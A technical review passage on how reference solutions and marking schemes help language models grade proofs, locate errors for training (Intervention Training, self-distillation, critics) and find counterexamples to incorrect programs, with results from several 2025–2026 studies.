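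A marking scheme helps partly by settling what the grades mean. Without one, the judges in Ma and colleagues' study were given a general scale, which assigns 3 or 4 to a proof that has some key ideas but is invalid overall. The marking schemes are often harsher and list observations that earn no points. A judge could therefore find every error in a weak proof, apply the general scale correctly and still grade it higher than the experts did. The prompt that supplied only the reference solution used the same general scale, which may be why R1 stayed so lenient.

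The judges also used the same marking schemes as the experts, an advantage they wouldn't have in ordinary use. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 the reference and a newly generated scheme, its error was 1.16 with a scheme by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.20 with one by o3. Both errors are lower than the 1.33 it had with the reference alone, but the new schemes gave only between a third and a half of the improvement that the original scheme did. The rest of the improvement seems to depend on the judge and the experts using the same scheme, although the new schemes may also have been worse.

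A marking scheme can also inherit the limits of the reference solution. In the ProofBench pipeline, a model writes the scheme from the official solution. Experts who reviewed early versions complained that partial credit usually followed the steps of that solution. For one olympiad problem, the contest's own scheme gave partial credit according to how strong a bound the student proved. A student who reached a weaker bound by another route would earn points under the contest's scheme but might earn none under the model's.

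### Flexible and strict instructions

Ma and colleagues tested two instructions for grading alternative proofs. Under the flexible instruction, the marking scheme is "advisory guidance, not a script". If the candidate uses another valid method, the judge should match the proof's steps to the scheme items that serve the same logical purpose, and shouldn't deduct points for a missing step that the method doesn't need. Under the strict instruction, the judge must follow the scheme.

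Given both the reference and the scheme, o3 had a lower error under the flexible instruction (0.96) than under the strict one (1.10). Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini had lower errors under the strict instruction, at 1.23 rather than 1.34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.27 rather than 1.37 for o4-mini. Ma and colleagues suggest that stronger models can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer guidance to keep them from giving too much credit.

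The strict instruction may mostly have made the judges harsher. It lowered the average grade from all three, which helped the two that had been grading too high but made o3 grade too low. All three also ranked the proofs less accurately. Gemini's tau, for example, fell from 0.53 to 0.48. If strictness had helped Gemini find more errors, its ranking should have improved.

Different instructions also complicate the comparison between contexts. The prompt with only the marking scheme told the judge to follow it exactly, while the main prompt with both the scheme and the reference solution was flexible. Five of the six judges had a lower error with the scheme alone, but this may be due to the stricter instructions rather than the absence of the reference. With strict instructions in both cases, adding the reference changed o3's error from 1.07 to 1.10, o4-mini's from 1.23 to 1.27 and Gemini's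 from 1.14 to 1.23, which are differences within the margin of error. The reference therefore seems to add little for a judge that already has a good marking scheme, and o3's apparent gain from having both may be due to the flexible instructions.

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *QED-Nano*, got similar results when choosing a judge to help train a small theorem-proving model. They tested gpt-oss-20b on 438 human-graded solutions and measured each grade relative to the judge's average for the same problem, so being equally lenient or harsh to every solution didn't affect the error. The error was 1.43 with a flexible prompt and 1.21 with a strict one. This is stronger evidence for strictness than the ProofBench rankings, because uniform harshness can't explain the improvement. However, the strict prompt still told the judge to give credit for other valid methods, as well as to penalise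 any omitted step of the scheme.

In a second test, Qu and colleagues added a reference solution to the marking scheme. The error rose slightly for all three judges, for example from 1.19 to 1.26 for gpt-oss-20b at medium effort. This evidence is weaker because they measured the error against Gemini 3 Pro's grades, not human ones.

Neither team reports results separately for proofs that used a different approach, so it isn't clear how many valid alternatives a strict judge marks down. In *When LLMs Help* (Mahinpei, Druchyna and Ribeiro, 2026), o3-mini did sometimes give a lower rating because a student's approach differed a lot from the instructor's. It was grading 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question in a university course, using the course's marking scheme and the instructor's solution.

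### Trojan-Bench

Ospanov and colleagues tested newer judges on their 48 USAMO solutions with planted errors. For each solution, they had chosen a target grade and errors that should lower its score to that grade. Two experts graded the solutions independently, agreeing with a QWK of 0.76, and then settled on one grade for each.

The judges graded either blind or with the full context, which combines the reference solution and the marking scheme, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. The table gives results for seven of the judges, using the average of 16 grades for each proof.

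| Judge | QWK, blind | QWK, full context | Bias, blind | Bias, full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (thinking) | 0.42 | 0.69 | −1.46 | −0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.43 | 0.68 | −0.25 | +0.44 |
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.59 | −0.63 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.39 | 0.49 | +1.56 | +1.33 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.53 | 0.43 | −0.08 | +1.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.43 | 0.31 | −0.92 | +1.92 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.28 | 0.08 | +1.04 | +2.92 |

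No judge scored above 0.53 when grading blind, and none reached 0.70 even with the full context. Ospanov and colleagues treat 0.70 as the minimum for automated grading, a figure they take from educational testing.

Extra context made the judges less lenient on ProofBench, but here it raised the grades of every judge in the table except Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5 went from grading too low to grading about one point too high. Much of this difference probably comes from how Ospanov and colleagues made their proofs. A correct solution with a planted error still has nearly all the structure and vocabulary of the reference, so a judge can find a passage to match almost every item in the marking scheme. The models that wrote the ProofBench proofs had no reference to imitate.

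### Why the full context made some judges worse

Ospanov and colleagues class GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B as smaller models. Averaged over single attempts, Qwen3-8B's QWK fell from 0.18 when grading blind to 0.08 with the full context, and its mean absolute error rose from 2.44 to 3.07. GPT-5-mini's QWK fell only from 0.46 to 0.42, which is less than its usual variation between attempts. In one set of single attempts, its QWK was higher with the full context, at 0.53 against 0.37. GPT-5-mini's tau also rose with the full context, from 0.34 to 0.44, so it ranked the proofs better while grading them too high.

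Ospanov and colleagues examined the cases with the largest gaps. For the cupcake solution with the wrong pairing, which deserves 0, GPT-5-mini's average grade was 0.75 blind and 5.62 with the full context. It identified the wrong setup in both conditions. With the marking scheme, it withheld the setup points but gave partial credit for the later steps, even while explaining that they relied on the mistaken definition.

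In other cases the judge's assessment of the mathematics changed. One candidate proof asserts an inequality that it should derive. GPT-5-mini, grading blind, described this step as "asserted without clear derivation". With the full context, it called the step "clear and valid" and gave the proof 7 out of 7 in all 16 attempts, although the experts gave it 1. Qwen3-8B, grading blind, wrote that another candidate's induction didn't establish the divisibility it needed. With the marking scheme, it gave the same proof full credit because the proof used the expected theorem and fractions.

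Ospanov and colleagues offer three explanations. A blind judge gives a single grade for the whole proof, so an early error can reduce the value of everything after it, while a judge with a marking scheme awards points item by item. The items also name the tools of the correct proof, which a flawed proof may use too. Finally, asking how many of 3 points a student earned may encourage a small deduction instead of a 0. They didn't test these explanations separately, which would require giving judges the marking scheme but asking for one overall grade.

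They attribute the problem to small models' weakness at tracing the consequences of an error, but size can't be the whole explanation. Gemini 3 Pro also gave generous credit for the later steps of the cupcake proof. The same kind of context raised the small Qwen3.5-9B's QWK from 0.47 to 0.70 on ProofBench, but on Trojan-Bench its QWK fell from 0.06 to 0.02 and its bias rose from +0.63 to +3.23. The harm seems to occur only when the judge matches phrases and the flawed proof closely resembles the reference.

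### Telling the judge what the error is

An answer key that identifies the error removes most of this difficulty. A small informal experiment with models from early 2025 used a problem from the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The task is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers, and the only answer is n = 1. For n ≥ 3, suppose that a, b and c have no common factor. Then b must be even, which makes a even, which makes c even, a contradiction. The proof from OpenAI's o3-mini also used this argument for n = 2, where c need not be even, so the proof was incomplete although the answer was right.

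o3-mini graded this proof four times without a reference and gave it full marks each time. DeepSeek-R1 caught the error in two of four attempts. The experimenter then gave o3-mini a description of the error and asked it to rate, from 1 to 4, how well a critique of the proof matched that description. It gave R1's correct critique an average of 3.75 and its own favourable assessment a 1 in all four runs. GPT-4o, an older model, gave similar ratings.

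This is one easy example, but in AdvancedMathBench gpt-oss-120b could also recognise descriptions of errors, though it was poor at finding the errors itself. Somebody has to find the error before such a key can be written, so these keys are useful for testing verifiers but not for checking a new proof. A marking scheme can partly substitute for such a key, since it lists errors that its writer expects.

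### Better error finding or less leniency?

In the ProofBench results, giving o3 a reference solution and marking scheme lowered its grades for weak proofs and raised them for strong ones. Without this context, o3 graded proofs worth 0 to 2 points about 1.7 points too high. With it, o3 gave proofs worth 5 to 7 points about 0.8 points more than it did without it. The context therefore did more than make o3 subtract the same amount from every grade, which could have improved its average grade without detecting any new errors.

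Ma and colleagues also found that blind o3 graded proofs 1.4 points too high on average when it couldn't solve the problem well. They conclude that a model that struggles to solve a problem also has more trouble judging progress on it. That fits the results of *No Free Labels*, but these problems presumably also had more weak proofs, which o3 generally graded too high.

A selection test is further evidence that judges with more context are better at telling stronger proofs from weaker ones. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and judges tried to pick the best proof for each problem. By the experts' grades, ProofGrader's picks averaged 4.14, while perfect picks would have averaged 4.62. When o3 judged proofs only as correct or incorrect, its picks averaged 2.48. Judges that graded without context also did clearly worse than those with a marking scheme. Uniform leniency wouldn't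 affect these picks, because it wouldn't change how a judge ranks the proofs.

A judge can rank proofs well by how many of the required steps each completes, without identifying the errors that make them fail. ProofBench and Trojan-Bench score only the judge's grade, not its explanation.

In one experiment, Ospanov and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate the arguments, with the same reference and marking scheme as before. Its QWK rose from 0.45 to 0.63, and its bias fell from +1.38 to +0.34. For the proof whose off-by-one error it had earlier treated as a typo, it gave top ratings to the arguments for 7 and for 5, which was the correct grade. The procedure chose 5 only because it breaks ties in favour of the lower grade, so the judge reached the right grade without determining how serious the error was.

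Model graders can also be stricter than human graders. In the university course, Mahinpei and colleagues found that o3-mini and the graduate teaching assistants gave a solution the same quality rating 67% of the time, while graduate and undergraduate assistants agreed 87% of the time. When the assistants disagreed with each other, one of them had often missed an error. When o3-mini disagreed with them, it had often correctly found the mistake but treated it as more serious than they did. It also penalised skipped steps that the course allowed. Teaching assistants who compared its written feedback with their colleagues' often found it useful for proofs with major errors, even though they wouldn't have given the same grades.

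## Using the located error to repair a solution and train the model

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training makes its successful attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The 68 candidate would get 0 for the whole solution, although its first step is correct and its second omits only one number from a list. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps deserve credit or blame.

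In GRPO, a common training method, the model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and each attempt's "advantage" is essentially its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25. Training then reinforces every step of the successful attempts with a weight of 0.75 and discourages every step of the failed ones, including correct steps, with a weight of 0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

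Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, worked with olympiad-level problems on which more than 80% of the groups of attempts contained no correct one at the start of training. The failed attempts often began well, as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they used to find the errors, placed more than 60% of the first errors after the 50th step. One remedy is to train a separate model to score each step, but this is expensive, and a low score doesn't supply a better step.

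### Intervention Training

Yang and colleagues instead had the model compare its own failed attempt with a reference solution and write a replacement for the first wrong step. They call the replacement an intervention and the method Intervention Training. In the main experiments, one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, does all the work:

1. The model attempts a problem x. Its attempt consists of steps y₁, y₂, … and ends in a wrong answer.
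2. The model then sees the problem, the reference solution and the attempt. It checks every step and names the first critical error, at step t. A critical error is a factual mistake or logical fallacy that the attempt does not later correct.
3. In the same response, it writes a single corrected step, zₜ, to replace yₜ.
4. The reference is removed, and the model continues 32 times from y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, zₜ. The intervention stays in the training set only if at least one continuation reaches the correct answer.
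5. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write the prefix and the intervention when it sees only the problem. It does this by increasing log p(zₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) plus the sum of log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁) over the steps i before t.
6. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with rewards for final answers, continues from the fine-tuned model.

For the 68 candidate, the prefix would be step 1 and the intervention would be "Remainder 1: 1, 7, 13, …, 97, which is 17 numbers". The model would not train on the rest of the solution.

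Training worked better when the text left out the ending. On 235 problems, a model fine-tuned on prefixes and interventions solved 202 at least once. Adding the successful continuations to the training text reduced this to 111, perhaps because the model then explored fewer endings. Leaving out the prefixes reduced it to 162. Yang and colleagues suggest that without them the model may start a problem differently, so that the intervention no longer fits. Skipping the filter in step 4 made little difference, with 196 problems solved.

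In one of their published examples, the task is to find the smallest possible number of distinct blocks of 2,025 consecutive terms in an infinite sequence of integers that never settles into a repeating pattern. The answer is 2,026. The number of distinct blocks must grow each time the block length grows by one, because otherwise each block would determine the next term and the sequence would eventually repeat. There are at least two blocks of length 1, so there are at least k + 1 of length k. A sequence of 0s and 1s called the Fibonacci word has exactly k + 1.

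In step 14 of its attempt, the model claimed that a sequence with finitely many distinct blocks must eventually repeat, and it concluded that the minimum was infinite. With the reference, the model correctly identified step 14 as the error, but its explanation was muddled. It said that the claim holds for sequences with finitely many values, then gave a two-valued sequence as a counterexample. In its intervention, the model suggested considering sequences of 0s and 1s and stated that the Fibonacci word has exactly k + 1 distinct blocks of length k.

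### The test on 334 problems

Before any training, Yang and colleagues tested the interventions on 334 olympiad problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in any of 128 attempts. They had the model continue from several starting points without access to the reference solution.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once | Successful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 40 | 0.098% |
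| Prefix and original wrong step | 29 | 0.071% |
| Prefix only | 31 | 0.073% |
| Prefix and intervention written without the reference | 47 | 0.171% |
| Prefix and intervention written with the reference | 80 | 1.56% |
| The same, written by Qwen3-4B (tuned for reasoning) | 73 | 2.65% |
| The same, written by Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 101 | 2.87% |

The first row shows how much luck contributes, since a model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually fail 128 times in a row but may succeed in the next batch. Cutting the attempt just before the supposed error did no better than starting again, and solved only two more problems than keeping the error. Success was about 22 times as likely with the intervention written using the reference as with the error kept, but only about one continuation in 64 succeeded, and 254 of the problems remained unsolved.

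Yang and colleagues report 32 continuations per problem, but the first four rows of the table fit 128 better. With 32, a success rate of 0.098% would mean about 10 successes, too few to solve 40 problems. If the interventions written with the reference had only 32 continuations per problem, the table understates their advantage in problems solved.

The larger model wrote better interventions. The reasoning-tuned model's interventions solved seven fewer problems than those of Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning-tuned model's failure to follow instructions. It sometimes began solving the problem halfway through the comparison, or left out the tags that marked its intervention. But the difference is small, and its interventions led to a higher share of successful continuations, so this is weak evidence that following instructions matters more than reasoning.

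### Location or content?

Cutting the attempt gained almost nothing, so the benefit in this test came from what the intervention added. Comparing the two intervention conditions doesn't separate how much the reference helps in locating the error from how much it helps in writing the correction, because the model without the reference had to do both on its own. A cleaner test would use the reference to locate the error, then have the model write the correction without it.

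The test also doesn't show that the model found the right step, because Yang and colleagues never compared its choices with human labels. If the real error came before the cut, the prefix would still contain it, and continuing from there would be unlikely to help. The model may also have repeated its mistake after a correct cut. With a reference, the best models in Srivatsa and colleagues' study located only about half of the first errors in solutions that averaged 13 steps. Yang and colleagues' attempts averaged nearly 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and often had more than a hundred steps, so the 4B model probably missed many errors.

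An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that a more accurate cut can help even without an intervention. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the errors and wrote the interventions for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 235 problems that the small model had failed in 32 attempts. Starting again solved 98 problems, continuing from the cut solved 120, and adding the intervention solved 145. Almost half of the gain came from locating the error. However, the model solved 98 of these problems just by starting again, which shows that they were easier for it, so a second try at the faulty step was more likely to succeed.

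In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) found a larger benefit from knowing an error's location on simple tasks, such as sorting words, closing brackets and keeping track of swapped objects. Their dataset contains 2,186 solutions by Google's PaLM 2, and people labelled the first mistake in most of them. GPT-4, the best of five models, identified the exact step, or the absence of a mistake, in only 52.9% of cases.

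PaLM 2 then received the labelled location of the mistake but no correction. It regenerated the mistaken step up to eight times, until the result differed from the original, and continued from there. This fixed between 18% and 44% of the solutions with wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when the step was chosen at random. The procedure also turned some correct answers into wrong ones, at most 11% on any task.

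The two studies probably got different results because the mistakes were of different kinds. In one of Tyen and colleagues' examples, a step in a word-sorting solution leaves "hypochlorite" out of a partial list. PaLM 2 can list the words correctly, so another try has a good chance of success. A model that doesn't think of the Fibonacci word is likely to go wrong again at the same place, even if told where it is. Unlike Yang and colleagues' cut, Tyen and colleagues' method also had reliable labels and rejected exact repetitions of the faulty step.

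The procedure doesn't need perfect labels. When Tyen and colleagues simulated error finders of varying accuracy, it still worked well with one that was right about 60% to 70% of the time. They also trained a small model to find mistakes, each time training on four tasks and testing on the fifth. It beat a prompted PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its best accuracy was 38%, well below the 60% to 70% that worked in the simulation.

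### Leakage from the reference

An intervention can succeed on the 334-problem test either by repairing an error or by passing on part of the reference solution. To prevent the most obvious leak, Yang and colleagues instructed the model not to give away the exact answer and to check whether its intervention contained it. They also discarded the few interventions that did.

The intervention about the Fibonacci word passed the model's own check because it doesn't contain the number 2,026. But it gives the formula k + 1, and the problem gives k = 2,025, so a continuation could add 1 and receive the reward without proving that no sequence has fewer blocks. Similarly, an intervention for the 68 candidate that stated "33 numbers are divisible by neither 2 nor 3" would omit the answer, 67, but leave only a subtraction to do.

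Another question in the model's check makes such leaks more likely, because it requires the model to revise any intervention that lacks a key insight needed to solve the problem. An intervention that corrected the error but left the main idea for the model to find would therefore fail. The filter in step 4 may also favor leaks, because interventions that reveal more are more likely to lead to a correct answer.

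An intervention is similar to a hint, but it responds to a particular attempt. Yang and colleagues compared it with a conventional hint, taken from the first third of the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 11 when continuing from the prefix with a hint, 18 with an intervention and 25 with both. However, they had chosen these problems because the model had failed all 16 attempts with a hint, which puts hints at a disadvantage.

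Leakage is not always harmful in training. Qwen3-4B-Instruct may well have had knowledge of the Fibonacci word and just not used it, in which case learning to try such sequences could help with other problems. The danger is that the model instead learns to state a fact about one problem that it had no way of inferring. Results on new problems are the best test of which it has learned.

### Results after training

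Of 4,048 hard problems, 1,076 had an intervention that led to at least one correct answer. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on these and then ran 400 steps of reinforcement learning. They compared the result with several other ways of using the reference solutions. In the table, the AMO-Bench and Apex Shortlist columns give the percentage of problems solved at least once in eight attempts, and the other columns give average accuracy.

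| Training | IMO-AnswerBench | HMMT, Nov. 2025 | AMO-Bench | Apex Shortlist | Training problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7 | 41.6 | 26.2 | 20.8 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning (RL) | 23.5 | 46.5 | 35.2 | 22.7 | 13.5 |
| RL with hints | 16.9 | 47.3 | 33.3 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Reference solutions, then RL | 11.6 | 27.5 | 25.2 | 20.5 | 19.1 |
| Attempts rewritten in full, then RL | 15.5 | 38.7 | 36.7 | 23.9 | 23.2 |
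| Interventions, then RL | 25.6 | 49.8 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 28.8 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise the gain of nearly 14 points on IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning alone produced almost 12 of them. The remaining 2.2 points amount to less than one problem, because they tested on only 40 of the benchmark's problems. Their overall average, 33.7 against 28.3 for reinforcement learning alone, includes the training problems. Excluding those, the averages across the four tests are 34.9 and 32.0. Interventions therefore added about 3 points on new problems and 15 on the training problems, so some of what the model learned was probably specific to the training problems.

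Fine-tuning on the reference solutions did worse than reinforcement learning alone on all four tests. The references contain more information than the interventions, but their wording is very unlike the model's own. Yang and colleagues found that imitating the references made the model's output more random, which is a poor start for reinforcement learning. An intervention is usually shorter than 200 tokens, and the model itself wrote both the intervention and the prefix. Locating the error therefore helps training by keeping the text the model must learn close to what it would have written anyway.

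There is some evidence that the model learned to correct itself. After fine-tuning, it assigned higher probability to suitable interventions on unseen problems. On a problem from the 2024 olympiad shortlist, it replaced the formula it had assumed after finding that the formula conflicted with its result for n = 3. But Yang and colleagues did not test whether the model had become better at checking a given solution.

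### A teacher that sees the solution

In on-policy self-distillation, a model learns from a copy of itself that can see the reference, and neither copy has to name an error. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, call the copy with the reference the teacher and the other the student. The student writes an attempt y at problem x. The teacher reads the same attempt with the solution s in its prompt and, at each position n, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the total difference between the two sets of probabilities:

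loss = Σₙ D( p(· | x, s, y₁…yₙ₋₁) ‖ p(· | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) )

Here, yₙ is a token rather than a step, and D measures how far apart two probability distributions are. In the 68 candidate, after "Remainder 1:", a good teacher would give "1" a higher probability than "7". The student would then receive a correction exactly where it made the error, even though its attempt failed.

Zhao and colleagues reported that the method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B on three competition tests from 61.8 to 64.8, compared with 64.0 for GRPO. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained more, from 37.1 to 43.4. The trained models had no access to solutions during these tests, so they seem to have learned something from the solutions used in training.

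*Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) checked this by removing the solution from the teacher's prompt or replacing it with the solution to a different problem. The paper also varied the teacher's "thinking mode", in which Qwen3 models write out long reasoning before they answer. Zhao and colleagues had used a teacher with this mode on and a student with it off. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average scores on the same three tests.

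| Solution in the teacher's prompt | Teacher thinking, student tested with thinking | Teacher thinking, student tested without | Teacher not thinking, student tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem's own | 65.0 | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| None | 65.3 | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| Another problem's | 65.1 | 33.2 | 19.1 |
| (Before training) | 63.1 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

The problem's own solution gave no advantage in any column. The large gains in the third column came from the teacher's thinking mode, which the student learned to imitate even with its own thinking mode switched off. The student's answers became several times longer and often contained a stray end-of-thinking marker.

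Adhinarta and colleagues also tested SDPO, a related method whose teacher is given a successful attempt at the same coding problem and the errors from failed tests. On new problems, SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 2.6 to 4.9. On the problems used in training, SDPO raised scores by about 17 points, even on test cases the model had not seen. The models had apparently learned the solutions to those problems without improving at programming in general.

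*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (2026) similarly suggests that training can use incorrect expert solutions, though these were probably nearly correct and the tests covered only 4-billion-parameter models. *One Teacher, Many Views* (2026), however, found that replacing one valid reference solution with another could change the teacher's probabilities substantially. This is a form of leakage because the student can't know which route the reference takes. Averaging the teacher's probabilities over several partial references gave better results than using one complete reference.

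The solution may contribute so little because of the teacher's task. The teacher only assigns probabilities to the student's words, so it never writes out a comparison between the attempt and the solution, whereas Qwen3-4B-Instruct did so when proposing interventions. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) cites research showing that locating an error can require explicit reasoning, which such a teacher cannot do.

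### Training a critic

*Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests whether a model can still find errors without the reference. Tang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct other models' solutions, each paired with a correct reference solution to the same problem, and had it write critiques. The model first described the key ideas in the reference, then checked the candidate solution step by step, named the first error and wrote a correction. They then fine-tuned the same model on 170,000 of these critiques, with the references removed from the prompts.

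The trained critic was tested without references on PRM800K and ProcessBench. To succeed on a flawed solution, it had to come within one step of the labelled error and produce a valid correction. Training raised its average balanced F1 from 37.8 to 45.0. A control trained on critiques written without references reached only 38.7, so nearly all the gain depended on the references, which the model had seen only while writing its training data.

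Tang and colleagues also had to deal with leakage, because even with a reference, the model sometimes approved every step and then rejected the final answer for not matching the reference. A critic trained on such examples would learn to reject answers without finding an error. The researchers therefore kept a critique only if the model, checking blind, accepted the correction as fully valid. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 critiques, balanced F1 was 40.2 with this filter. Without it, the score was 37.2, slightly worse than with no training.

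About 92% of critiques on grade-school problems passed the filter, but only 27% of those on olympiad problems did. Training raised the critic's score from 68.9 to 80.2 on grade-school problems and from 25.5 to 32.5 on one set of olympiad problems, but only from 23.7 to 24.6 on PRM800K.

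## Finding a counterexample when the correct program is known

Most of the candidates discussed so far answer a single question, so a correct solution can contradict them directly. A program has to give the right output for every input the task permits, and a flawed program may fail on only a few. To prove a program wrong, a verifier has to produce an input on which the program fails.

Suppose the task is to read a list of one or more whole numbers and print the largest total of any unbroken run of numbers in it. For the list 3, −5, 4, 2, the answer is 6, the total of the last two numbers. The candidate is a short Python program:

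```
best = 0
run = 0
for x in numbers:
    run = max(run + x, 0)
    best = max(best, run)
print(best)
```

The program keeps a running total and resets it to 0 whenever it becomes negative. It correctly prints 6 for the list above, but for the list −2, −5 it prints 0, when the best possible total is −2. It fails only when every number is negative, a boundary case like the primes 2 and 3 in the earlier proof.

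A correct program might try every pair of start and end points, add up the numbers between them and keep the largest total. It prints the right answer for any list, including −2 for the list −2, −5. But its code contains nothing about negative numbers, so reading it doesn't suggest which list to try. The verifier has to choose the list itself, whereas in the problem about Abigail's lease, the question fixed the figures and the reference only had to supply one correct result.

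### REFUTE

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) introduced REFUTE, a benchmark of 324 incorrect programs that people had submitted to Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model receives the problem and the incorrect program, then writes a program that prints an input on which the incorrect one fails. This lets the model produce inputs too long or intricate to write out by hand.

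Sinha and colleagues filtered out easy cases, so the remaining errors are subtle. Codeforces shows a failing test in full only when it is small, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in its training data. A checking program first confirms that the model's proposed input meets the problem's constraints. It then runs the incorrect program and a correct one on that input, and the attempt succeeds if their outputs differ.

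The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high reasoning effort, found counterexamples for 8.6% of the programs. Sinha and colleagues then added the correct program to the prompt. In a separate test, they used a search that ran the correct program and compared its outputs with the candidate program's.

| Model | Use of the correct program | Without it | With it | Change in programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
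| o3-mini (high) | Reading | 8.6% | 9.3% | about +2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reading | 5.8% | 4.6% | about −4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Running | 4.0% | 15.1% | about +36 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Running | 4.0% | 9.9% | about +19 |

Reading the correct program changed the scores so little that the differences could easily be chance. Running it more than doubled both scores. R1 started lower in the search test, but its 9.9% is also well above the 5.8% it reached without searching. Sinha and colleagues report no result for o3-mini in this condition.

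They compare these scores with an estimate that o3-mini could solve 48.7% of the problems, and conclude that showing a program to be wrong can be harder than writing a correct one. They didn't have o3-mini solve the problems, but inferred the figure from its reported Codeforces rating and the problems' difficulty ratings. On this scale, a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating, so a contestant's rating implies an expected share of problems solved. This is a reasonable way to estimate an average, but it can't show whether o3-mini could solve a particular problem for which it failed to find a counterexample.

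### Reading the correct program and running it

A verifier that can run two programs can use stress testing to search for an input on which their outputs differ. It generates an input, checks that the input is valid, runs both programs and compares the outputs, then repeats this until they differ. This is simpler than working out from the code where the outputs would differ, which a verifier has to do if it can only read the programs. No general method can decide whether two programs agree on every input.

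Stress testing removes the need to know the right outputs, but finding an error still depends on which inputs are tried. If positive and negative numbers are equally likely, half of all one-number lists expose the error in the program above. Only 1 in 1,024 ten-number lists do, and about one in a billion thirty-number lists. A search that starts with very short lists would find the error quickly, while one that tries only long lists might never find it.

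Running the programs also works when they use completely different methods. Sinha and colleagues discuss brute force and Kruskal's algorithm, two ways of finding the cheapest set of roads that connects a group of towns. Brute force tries every set of roads. Kruskal's algorithm sorts the roads by cost and builds each one in turn, unless its two ends are already connected. If a candidate that uses Kruskal's algorithm checks for existing connections incorrectly, a brute-force reference has no matching step to compare it with. The arithmetic solutions that Li and colleagues rearranged pose a milder version of this problem. A stress test compares only outputs, so it doesn't need matching steps, and small maps would soon reveal the error.

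Even when it could run the correct program, DeepSeek-V3 failed to break about 85% of the submissions. This may be partly because models were poor at designing searches. Sinha and colleagues found that the models rarely tried random inputs unprompted. When the prompt asked for a randomised search, most models did worse overall, although they broke about 6% of the submissions for the first time.

Some errors appear only on inputs that a simple random search would almost never produce. For example, a program may decide whether two long strings are equal by comparing short codes computed from them, called hashes. Two different strings can have the same hash, but a counterexample needs an actual pair. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a module for finding such pairs. When there are M possible hashes, a pool of roughly √M random strings is likely to contain a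 matching pair, so a billion possible hashes require only tens of thousands of strings. For some larger hashes, the module calculates a matching pair directly. Only about 0.4% of the submissions called for this module, but it found a counterexample for each of them.

Being able to run a correct program also makes repeated guessing worthwhile. In *Beyond Problem Solving*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) created UOJ-Bench from submissions to the Universal Online Judge, a Chinese programming site. The site's users can submit inputs to try to break each other's accepted programs. The benchmark has 479 programs with overt errors, which the site's standard tests catch, and 1,046 with covert errors, which passed those tests but failed on an input that a user later found.

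On its first attempt, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found inputs that broke 44.2% of the programs with covert errors. With up to 100 attempts per program, it broke 93 of a sample of 100. The site ran a reference solution after every attempt, so one working input in a hundred was enough. Without the reference, the model would have had no reliable way to tell which inputs worked. In another test, gpt-oss-120b received the candidate program's output after each failed attempt and could use it to adjust the next one. Ten rounds with this feedback worked no better than ten independent attempts.

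A difference in output counts as an error only after two checks. The first is that the input is valid. *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025) notes that a program may still produce an output for an invalid input. For example, an empty list might make the two programs above behave differently, but this wouldn't count against the candidate because the task requires the list to contain at least one number.

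The other check is that the reference is correct. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Verdict* that a disagreement between two programs doesn't show which is wrong. An accepted program is not always a safe reference. Xu and colleagues collected 5,060 submissions that had full marks and no known errors, and gpt-oss-120b found counterexamples to more than 10% of them over many attempts. The collection favoured problems with a history of hidden errors, so the rate is probably lower elsewhere.

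### Why the REFUTE scores were so low

Scores on REFUTE are low largely because Sinha and colleagues selected subtle errors. In *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?*, Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested models from roughly the same period on a less strictly filtered set of incorrect Codeforces submissions. The models found counterexamples to between 29.0% and 43.8% of them. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.6%, while R1 itself scored only 5.8% on REFUTE.

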